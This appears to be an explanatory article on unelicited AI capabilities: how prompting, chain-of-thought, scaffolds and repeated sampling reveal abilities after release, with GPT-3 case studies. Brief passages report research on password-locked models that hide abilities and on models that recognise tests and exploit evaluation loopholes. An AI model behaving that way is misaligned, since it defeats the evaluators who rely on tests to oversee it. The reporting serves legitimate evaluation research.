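# Unelicited AI capabilities and capability levels recognized only in hindsight

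## Abilities a model has before anyone has shown them

AI models often turn out to have abilities that nobody had seen at release. Someone writes a better prompt, connects the model to a tool, builds different software around it or trains it a little further, and the model succeeds at a task it used to fail. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. A *latent capability* is an ability that a trained model has but has not yet shown. It becomes a *demonstrated capability* once someone records it in a test or in use, under stated conditions.

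The difference matters in practice because developers and regulators act on test results. They write *capability thresholds* into policies and rules. These are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or further assessment are required. They also rely on *threat assessments*, which are judgments made at a particular time about what harm a model could cause or help someone cause. If an ability is discovered in August, a threat assessment from March may already have been wrong when it was written.

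GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, is an early example of a model with abilities its developer did not anticipate. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, described the case at a conference in February 2023, according to *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Day. During training, the company found unexpected abilities, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. It learned that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript only after release, from a user's tweet. Amodei said that you have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, and he worried that a developer could build a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

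The Post did not name the user, but it was most likely Sharif Shameem, who ran a small web-software company called Debuild. On 17 July 2020 he tweeted that he had built a working app in React, a JavaScript toolkit, by describing it to GPT-3. The forum post *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* reproduces the tweet. If he is the user, the million is a figure of speech. *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed from that summer, reports that only a few companies and researchers had access at first, and that OpenAI then began to invite people from a waiting list. The group that found the ability within weeks was therefore fairly small.

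Shameem most likely put his code samples into GPT-3's prompt. Business Insider reported in a profile that he trained the model on samples from sites such as GitHub, and further training might have taught it something new. But Gwern Branwen, a writer who spent that summer experimenting with GPT-3 and published the results as *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), reports that OpenAI's interface offered no way to train the model as of mid-June, and attributes the code demonstrations to the default model.

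### What stays fixed and what varies

A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This produces a *base model*. Developers then refine it, partly by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards. The weights stay fixed once training ends. As Gwern explains, a user's question changes only the temporary numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output.

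A model's output depends on more than its weights, and the prompt matters more than most newcomers expect. One benchmark in OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance on it in the paper, but Gwern reports that it scored above 70% with better prompts. In translation from French, a prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one with only the labels "French:" and "English:", apparently because the examples read like a narrative to continue.

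Tools matter too, since a model with a calculator or a web browser can answer questions it would get wrong alone. The *scaffold*, the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes, also matters, as does the amount of computation a user allows when running the model. Bengio and colleagues credit much recent progress to systems that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Matuschak (2023) notes in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* that people discovered this technique well after GPT-3's development.

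A *post-training enhancement* is any technique that improves a finished model's performance without repeating its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

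*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs, and "AI system" for the model together with its interface, filters and other parts, though people often say "the model" when they mean more than the weights. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. Tests run the model through software called a *harness*, which includes any scaffold and the limits on time and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

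Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so one product name can cover several sets of weights. The claim that an ability "was there all along" only makes sense for a specific set of weights.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose a model's weights are fixed, and let c stand for everything else: the prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings, and computation allowed. Let P(c) be the chance that the model completes a given task under c. The model can do the task at level q if P(c) ≥ q for at least one permitted c. Finding one configuration that reliably works is enough to show this, but finding ten that fail doesn't rule it out, because nobody can try every prompt.

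Gwern wrote a sentence about this that people still repeat: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." It dates from GPT-3's first weeks in public. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter thread, quotes it from a tweet on 18 July 2020, along with Gwern's admission that a working prompt and settings eventually turned up in the overwhelming majority of apparent failures. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020), which is about how small changes to a prompt alter the fiction the model writes, also says that a failed task proves only that your prompt didn't work.

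Researchers can test whether failing to elicit an ability means a model lacks it by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to bring it out. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models with abilities hidden behind a password. On a code-writing task, neither prompting nor direct manipulation of the network's internal signals brought out the ability in the most resistant of these models, but fine-tuning did. A tester who could only use prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

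A single good output is weak evidence of an ability until someone reports how many attempts it took and who chose it. A program that picks letters at random will eventually produce a page of Shakespeare if someone discards everything else, but nobody would say it can write plays. For this reason, Gwern counted how many poems a person must read to find one worth keeping. It took 50 to 100 with the largest version of GPT-2, the predecessor model, and about five with GPT-3. A success also shows only that a model can do the task tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard.

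If the only question is whether *any* prompt works, no failure counts as evidence against an ability, and an enthusiast can defend every claim forever. Gwern's own practice was stricter than this. Before concluding that a model could not do something, Gwern checked whether the prompt was badly written or too long for the model's memory, whether the text encoding hid the relevant letters or digits, and whether random sampling had been unlucky. In one test, which asked for the parity of a string of digits, GPT-3 assigned almost exactly equal probabilities to 0 and 1 however many examples the prompt contained. That is better evidence that the ability is absent than a wrong answer would be, because a partly hidden ability should have shifted the probabilities a little.

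A more general fix is to limit the set of configurations. *Reachable capability* means what a named actor could get from a model with a stated amount of effort, money and time. The claim that no prompt elicits an ability is nearly untestable, but evidence can support or refute the claim that a team of three with two months and $50,000 would not elicit it.

Published research seldom states the limits of its tests. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They argue that a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. Yet they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. They sketch how the result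 of a weak test spreads. A clinical study tests a small, cheap model without examples, reasoning or tools, and its abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails", and clinicians and regulators cite it.

The audit has stronger evidence about reporting than about consequences. Its headline figure is a gap of 10.45 points between the median paper's models and the best then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the 746 papers that state their test date and have a scored model, the gap is 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor re-ran none of the experiments, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would remain with a better attempt.

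### Four dates

A model can have an ability before anyone has shown it, so the question of when the model reached a given capability level has more than one possible answer. In an invented example, a developer trains a model called Larch. Under the developer's policy, Larch reaches a capability threshold if it can complete, without help, at least 50 of 100 software jobs that would each take a skilled engineer a week.

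| Date | Month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | January | Larch's weights take their final form |
| Release | March | People outside the company can use Larch |
| First showing | July | An outside team completes 55 of the 100 jobs with Larch |
| Recognition | October | The developer repeats the result and announces that Larch has passed the threshold |

In February, the developer had run the same 100 jobs with a plain harness. Larch completed 20, and the company issued a threat assessment that placed the model below the threshold. In July, the outside team wrote a scaffold that let Larch keep notes, run its own code and review its mistakes, without changing the model's weights.

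Only the developer's staff could have found the ability in the two months before release, but any customer could have found it in the next four. From July to October, the result was public but the official assessment had not been updated to reflect it. Whether the model already had the ability in April is less clear. Its weights were the same as in July, so on one reading it did. Whether anyone could have elicited the ability then depends on who was trying and what tools and methods they had. If the scaffold needed only well-known parts and two weeks' work, a competent team could have had the July result in April. If it relied on an idea published in June, a team in April would have had to come up with that idea themselves.

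Developers sometimes see an ability before release, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-3's Italian and Python. A developer may also act as if a model had crossed a capability level without any demonstration that it has. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

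### Why recognition comes late

Larch, as described, is a case of missing elicitation. The February harness gave the model no way to keep notes or check its work, and nobody tried anything better until July. More effort in February would have helped if someone had known what to try.

A faulty test delays recognition in a different way. Suppose the February harness had been excellent and Larch had completed 60 of the 100 jobs, but a third of the automatic checkers rejected correct work. If the broken checkers were spread evenly across the jobs, the recorded score would have been 40. Larch would have shown the ability in February, and the company could have found this by regrading the saved answers. A test can also be too easy. If the 100 jobs had each taken an hour and both Larch and its predecessor had completed 98, the scores would not have measured their ability to do week-long work.

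The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 supposedly could not answer, but they tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The game altered the sampling, used a model fine-tuned for adventure stories, and answered the first custom prompt with the older GPT-2. Gwern reports that when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The behavior of newer models adds another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues find that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and they conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

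Sometimes the delay comes from how the level is defined. Suppose Larch's threshold had been "doubles the output of a team of engineers". Testing this would require giving Larch to a team for a few months and comparing the team's output with what it would have produced otherwise. The engineers would get better at using Larch during that time, so the measured effect would mix the model's ability with their practice. Even perfect elicitation in February would not have produced the answer much sooner, and it would still be hard to name the month when Larch first showed the ability.

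## Step-by-step reasoning, found after GPT-3's release

Language models solve many more arithmetic problems if they write out the intermediate steps before answering. Prompting them to do this is called *chain-of-thought prompting*. People, including Matuschak, often cite this step-by-step reasoning as an ability that GPT-3 had long before anyone noticed. That is partly right, but users found the technique sooner than the academic papers suggest, and the best-known scores come from later models than the GPT-3 of 2020.

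### From a game to a published method

GPT-3 wrote fluent prose in 2020 but was bad at adding long numbers. That summer, players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, found that when they wrote scenes in which a character explained a calculation one step at a time, the character often reached the right result where a direct question had failed. Users shared tricks like this on blogs and social media, mostly without measuring how often they worked. Gwern's *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* describes a different fix for arithmetic, which was to add commas to the numbers. This changed how the text encoding split up the digits, and GPT-3's results improved greatly.

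In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the worked examples in a prompt often don't teach GPT-3 anything, but help it locate a task it has already learned. They tried one of their own prompts, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", on a simple arithmetic problem but didn't measure its effect across a benchmark.

In December 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (*Show Your Work*) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. This greatly improved results on tasks ranging from long addition to predicting what a computer program would do. These models had been given further training, but the researchers were surprised to find that models could also do complex calculations in steps after seeing only a few examples in the prompt.

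Two papers in 2022 then showed how much step-by-step reasoning prompting alone could elicit. In January, a team at Google put worked solutions into the prompt. In May, a team from the University of Tokyo and Google replaced the worked solutions with a single sentence.

### One problem, two prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) opens with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Before this problem, the prompt shows the model a solved one, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The paper compares two versions of the prompt, which differ only in how they present the answer to the solved problem.

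| | Plain prompt | Stepwise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Roger's tennis balls, as solved in the prompt | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11; so 11 |
| The model's answer about the apples | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9; so 9 |

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022) uses a prompt with no solved problems. The researchers give the model a question and begin its answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues from there. They then give it the question and its reasoning again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and take the first number it writes next.

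### What the 2022 experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models, including versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion weights. They did not train any of the models further. They wrote eight solved problems by hand and used them for four of their five sets of math word problems. They also tested common-sense questions and simple puzzles, such as joining the last letters of two names.

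Kojima and colleagues used 12 test sets. Most of their results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. GSM8K and MultiArith are both sets of multi-step, school-level word problems, and GSM8K is harder.

| Model | Test | Stepwise method | Plain prompt (%) | Stepwise prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | Eight solved problems | 17.9 | 56.9 |
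| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Eight solved problems | 15.6 | 48.7 |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | Added sentence | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Added sentence | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| PaLM 540B | MultiArith | Added sentence | 25.5 | 66.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | Added sentence | 17.7 | 78.7 |

The previous best result on GSM8K, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on math word problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. PaLM narrowly beat it with eight worked examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

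Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning barely changed or lowered performance on one-step problems. It also made models with well below about 100 billion weights perform worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Kojima and colleagues saw no gain on common-sense questions, where the model often reasoned sensibly but then chose several multiple-choice options instead of one.

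The wording also mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, more than 20 points below "Let's think step by step." Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps scored 72.2%, so a prompt published in February 2021 already produced most of the improvement. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

Some of the measured gains come from a weak baseline. One puzzle describes a coin that several people flip or leave alone, and asks whether it still shows heads. In the main comparison, the added sentence raised text-davinci-002's score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.8% mostly reflects a bad way of asking for the answer. When Kojima and colleagues asked for it with the words "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without the added sentence and 87.8% with it, which is still a large gain.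 On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same change in wording removed the gain completely.

The coin puzzle also weakens the evidence from Gwern's parity test, in which GPT-3 split its probability almost evenly between 0 and 1. The puzzle is a parity problem too, since the coin shows heads if the number of flips is even. A later model went from near chance to 87.8% on it by writing out steps. An even split is therefore good evidence that the model can't answer immediately, but it doesn't show whether the model could answer by writing out steps.

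### Why writing the steps helps

GPT-3 and PaLM are *transformers*, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer uses the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another while the model produces one token. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers. If a problem requires n operations, each using the result of the one before and taking k layers, the model can answer immediately only if n × k is at most 96.

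Writing removes this limit. Once the model has written "3" for the apples left after lunch, that 3 becomes part of the input, and the next calculation starts again from the first layer. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can perform up to about L × (T + 1) sequential operations. The text also works as memory. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as a workspace in which later steps reuse earlier results, but adds that these workspaces grow with the calculation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

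In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that must answer immediately can't solve some simple problems, such as tracking which of a few states a machine is in as it reads an input of any length. The transformer can solve that problem if it can first write intermediate tokens in proportion to the input's length. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently.

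These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may never find that setting. They also don't explain why the model got the apples problem wrong when it answered immediately, since a subtraction followed by an addition should fit easily into 96 layers. For short problems, the likelier explanation is what the model learned in training. Ordinary text contains many small calculations like 23 − 20 = 3, so each written step is a familiar prediction, but training may never have produced a reliable way to do both steps at once.

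Wei and colleagues tested several explanations with altered prompts. In one test, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. It scored about the same as with the plain prompt. This fits the argument about layers, even though the dots gave the model extra computation. A result calculated in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. A token that is always a dot carries no result back, so the dots don't lengthen the chain of dependent operations.

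In another version, the model gave its answer before its reasoning. That didn't help either, so the steps do more than activate relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

### Which GPT-3 had the ability

OpenAI changed GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022. The claim that one sentence raised GPT-3 from 18% to 79% refers to text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on data collected up to June 2021. An appendix to Kojima and colleagues' paper also gives MultiArith scores for davinci, the original GPT-3, and for text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-following version.

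| Prompt | davinci (original) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight problems with answers only | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight problems with worked solutions | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

With eight worked solutions in the prompt, GPT-3's original weights solved 44.3% of the problems, more than five times as many as when the prompt gave only the answers. This required no tools or further training. Anyone with access in the summer of 2020 could have written the eight solutions, and AI Dungeon players already had the basic idea. The claim that GPT-3 had an undiscovered ability to reason in steps is therefore correct, at least for easy word problems.

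The single sentence did much less for the original model, raising davinci's score by 15.7 points to 19.0%. The later training without the sentence added 14.4 points, so text-davinci-002 scored almost as high on the question alone. Together, the sentence and the training added 75.4 points, far more than the sum of their separate gains. The later training may have taught the model to reason in steps, or it may have made an existing ability easier to bring out with a short request, and the scores fit both explanations. Kojima and colleagues say the published details of OpenAI's instruction data show no special focus on multi-step reasoning, but they note that OpenAI had released little about what went into each version.

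Whether GPT-3 "had" the ability in 2020 also depends on the pass mark. These scores are high enough to show that it did if the mark is 40% on MultiArith, but not if it is 50%. They also come from a single test set, and they apply to the 2020 model only if OpenAI was still serving the original weights under the name davinci when Kojima and colleagues ran the tests through its interface in April and May 2022. The smaller versions of the original GPT-3 stayed below 7% with every prompt, which suggests that the ability came with size.

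### The failures that Marcus and Davis collected

People were already arguing in 2020 about whether GPT-3's failures came from the model or its users. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August article in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported major problems in every kind of reasoning they tried. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran their prompts. Gwern's complaint that they tested through AI Dungeon is only partly right. They used the game to choose their prompts and dropped the ones it answered well, but their published results came from GPT-3 itself.

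*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 runs, which Marcus and Davis graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these totals "essentially meaningless", since they designed the prompts to be hard and then kept the ones the game had gotten wrong.

The list is still useful because Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt with two groups of settings. *Temperature* controls how randomly GPT-3 chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one. Summers-Stay preferred a temperature of 0.7, with a penalty on repeated words. The first 45 entries include 21 correctly typed prompts that he ran both ways. By Marcus and Davis's grades, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 of the 21 at temperature zero and on only 2 at the other settings.

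In one prompt, a person is born while the mother is in Barcelona and the father is in Tokyo. GPT-3 put the birth in Barcelona at temperature zero and in Tokyo at the other settings. Another prompt asks how to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half at temperature zero and taking the table apart at the other settings. The weights and the prompt were the same both times, so a single failed run is weak evidence of whether the model could answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-3 often wrote more at the other settings, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, and each prompt was run only once at those settings.

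GPT-3 failed six of the 21 prompts both ways. In a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, it had the drinker die or become very sick. It also suggested drying out rain-soaked flour, and digging through dishwashing detergent to reach the flour underneath. These are the more convincing failures on the list, but Marcus and Davis tried only one wording of each. Critics also objected that many of the prompts are odd stories. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and an odd story may well continue oddly, so a strange ending doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the situation.

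Gwern replied to failures like these with new prompts and settings, and reports that this often worked. But some of the best-known retests changed the model as well. In January 2020, before GPT-3 was released, Marcus had published a list of questions that GPT-2 had failed. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled every one of these it was tested on, and that Gwern had already found the same with more thorough tests. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, counted only five to seven correct answers out of nine. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so its success shows that the larger model was better, but not whether a better prompt would have helped GPT-2.

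The retests in 2022 have the same problem. Alexander retested six of GPT-3's published failures on text-davinci-002, which got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 prompts from their original collection on text-davinci-002 and graded 50% as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. The newer model correctly replaced the soaked flour and turned the dining table sideways, but it still dug through the detergent, and it now said that the child of the parents in Barcelona and Tokyo was born on an airplane.

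Text-davinci-002 also got a sum wrong that the 2020 model had got right. In the problem, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The 2020 model gave the answer seven, and text-davinci-002 gave five. The problem has the same form as the apple problem, and text-davinci-002 solved most problems of that kind when Kojima and colleagues prompted it to work in steps. Davis and Marcus asked it only to finish the sentence, so their result doesn't show that the model couldn't do the sum.

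Retesting published questions is also risky because OpenAI may have trained later versions of GPT-3 on well-known failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, describes a question about a spurious correlation that had once drawn several nonsensical answers from GPT-3 but now drew the same sensible reply every time. If OpenAI did train on such failures, as the post's title hints, success on those questions would be even weaker evidence of what the 2020 weights could do.

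### Models that reason without being asked

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering, even when the user didn't ask it to. Other developers followed with similar systems, now called *reasoning models*.

Asking reasoning models to think step by step improves their accuracy little. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). The request raised the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by only about three percentage points, and answers took longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with the request than without it.

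Researchers still disagree about how much the written steps contribute to these newer models' answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which researchers removed half of the steps and the model did almost as well. This is compatible with the argument about layers, since a long chain can contain many steps the answer doesn't depend on. But it means readers can't assume the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer.

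In 2026, leaving "Let's think step by step" out of a prompt probably lowers a model's test score very little, but switching off its reasoning mode, a setting that few papers disclose, is likely to lower the score much more.

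## What tools, scaffolds and extra computation add to a finished model

By itself, a language model only turns one piece of text into another, so it can't open a file, run a program or look anything up. Chain-of-thought prompting lets the model use its own written steps as memory. A scaffold adds the results of the model's actions to the text the model reads next. Testers can also let the model make more attempts or work for longer. In published tests, the gains from such changes range from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points.

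### How an agent scaffold works

People usually call a model that works through a scaffold an *agent*. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a small company's website is down and fix it.

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes the task, lists the available tools and explains how to ask for one.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command to show the last 50 lines of the server's log.
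3. The scaffold, which is an ordinary computer program, finds the command in the model's text, runs it on the server and adds the output to the record of the session. The log shows that the disk is full.
4. The model writes a note, "Disk full, find the largest files", and the scaffold saves it.
5. The scaffold sends the record back to the model, which writes its next action. Over several rounds, the model lists the largest files, compresses some old logs, restarts the server and loads the home page to check the repair.
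6. The model reports that it has finished, or the scaffold stops it at a limit on tokens, time or money.

The model's weights do not change during the repair. The agent can succeed because it gets facts that were never in the model's training data, such as the state of this particular disk, and because the model can try another command when one fails. A model that had to write the whole repair at once would have no way to check what was wrong first.

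An agent's record grows with every step, and on a long task it eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. Many scaffolds then have the model replace the older steps with a summary, a technique known as *compaction*. The scaffold used in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction or something like it, an agent can't use a budget of millions of tokens in a single run.

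Scaffolds differ mainly in their tools and in how they manage this record. Some have tools for one kind of work, such as the debugger that Google's Naptime project gave a model to help it find security flaws. Others split a task among several copies of the model, or have the model propose several actions at each step and choose one.

### Many attempts and a way to choose

Since a model normally picks its tokens partly at random, a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call *pass@k*, is therefore

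pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A tester who ran the problem once would most likely record a failure. But if the success rate is 0.01%, 100 attempts give only about a 1% chance of a success, so repetition helps little with problems the model almost never solves.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. An average score of 2% on a benchmark could mean that the model has a 2% chance of solving each problem, in which case it would solve about 87% of them within 100 attempts at each. It could also mean that the model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case it would still solve only 2% after 100 attempts. A single run of the benchmark isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

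Pass@k also counts a success if any of the k attempts is correct, but somebody still has to find the correct one. Picking one of the 100 attempts at random brings the success rate back to 2%. A checker that accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones would accept, on average, 2 correct solutions and 4.9 wrong ones out of 100 attempts, so only 29% of the accepted solutions would be right. Making 1,000 attempts doesn't raise that share, because the numbers of correct and wrong solutions grow in the same proportion. Only a checker that rejects every wrong solution gives the full 87%.

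This is why repeated sampling works best on tasks with a reliable test that takes little time or money. Running a program's tests shows whether it passes, and trying a stolen password shows whether it opens the account. A business plan has no such test, and testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks and ruin expensive materials.

When there is no exact test, developers use substitutes. One is a majority vote, in which the model submits its most common answer. This works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, so a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will still fail if it makes the same mistake more often than that. Another is a second model that judges solutions. The earlier record of 55% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, came from a system of this kind. According to Davidson and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3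 to predict whether a solution was correct, using attempts at 7,500 training problems. The system then wrote 100 solutions to each test problem and submitted the one with the highest rating. With this method, a model with 6 billion weights beat a 175-billion-weight model fine-tuned to answer directly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a stricter check in 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle, each guessing at the rule, and scored 43%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Each program can be run on the solved pairs, and any that doesn't reproduce them must be wrong. This check rejects almost all the programs, though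 a wrong rule can fit a few examples by accident.

The best competition entries on ARC-AGI-1 had improved from 20% in 2020 to only 33% in 2024. They ran under different rules, so their scores are only loosely comparable with Greenblatt's 43%. That score also reflects the prompts, sampling and selection together, so it doesn't show how much the sampling added. ARC Prize concludes more generally from such results that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of the computation used, as long as the search has an external verifier that contains the answer.

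### Pooling 21 models

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from one model to many. They gave each of 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks and estimated how well a user could do by always choosing the best model or the best answer. If model i solves a question with probability p_i and each model gets k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_i)^k over all models, which is the same as pass@k when there is only one model.

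| What the user can do | Average score | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Use the benchmark's best single model, once | 82.4% | – |
| Choose the best model for each question in advance | 88.8% | 54% |
| Ask all 21 models once and pick a correct answer if there is one | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ask all 21 models ten times and pick a correct answer if there is one | 95.2% | 82% |

The paper's subtitle states that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the reduction in errors from pooling 21 models, and it doesn't measure any one model's hidden ability. Asking each model once already removes 66% of the errors, so the other nine rounds of attempts add much less than the pooling and the judge do.

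The last two rows also assume a judge that costs nothing and never makes a mistake, as Fowler and colleagues stress. On some tests, such a judge accounts for nearly all of the score. The pooled models score 100% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, usually with four possible answers. If 21 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, so a perfect judge choosing among their guesses would score almost 100%.

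The result for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical command-line tasks, is more informative because guessing doesn't work there and a user may well be able to test whether the job is done. The best single model completed 40.8% of the tasks, and the pool with ten attempts each completed 74.2%. The average cost per task rose from $2.61 to about $123. An organization with a good test and a moderate budget could therefore get much more from the available models together than any one of them had shown. More efficient selection methods would probably reduce the cost.

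### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on a math benchmark may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues probably made the first systematic attempt to measure many enhancements in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute C, and an enhancement raises its score from s to s*. Let C′ be the compute that the developer would have needed to reach s* without the enhancement. Then

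compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations might score 40% on a test, and 52% with a new scaffold. If a model without the scaffold needs 5 × 10^24 operations to reach 52%, the scaffold's gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from published papers rather than running experiments, so they could usually estimate only a minimum for each gain. Toolformer, for instance, is a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although its training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations and GPT-3's took 3.1 × 10^23, about 20 times as many. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

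Other gains were estimated by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. One group of researchers improved a math verifier by having people check each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, which added 8 points. Training a model with 200 times as much compute had added 20 points. Under this assumption, the improvement from checking each step was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

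The table gives one example of each of their five kinds of enhancement.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
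| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that rates 100 math solutions | More than 26 | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on math | 10% | Unchanged |

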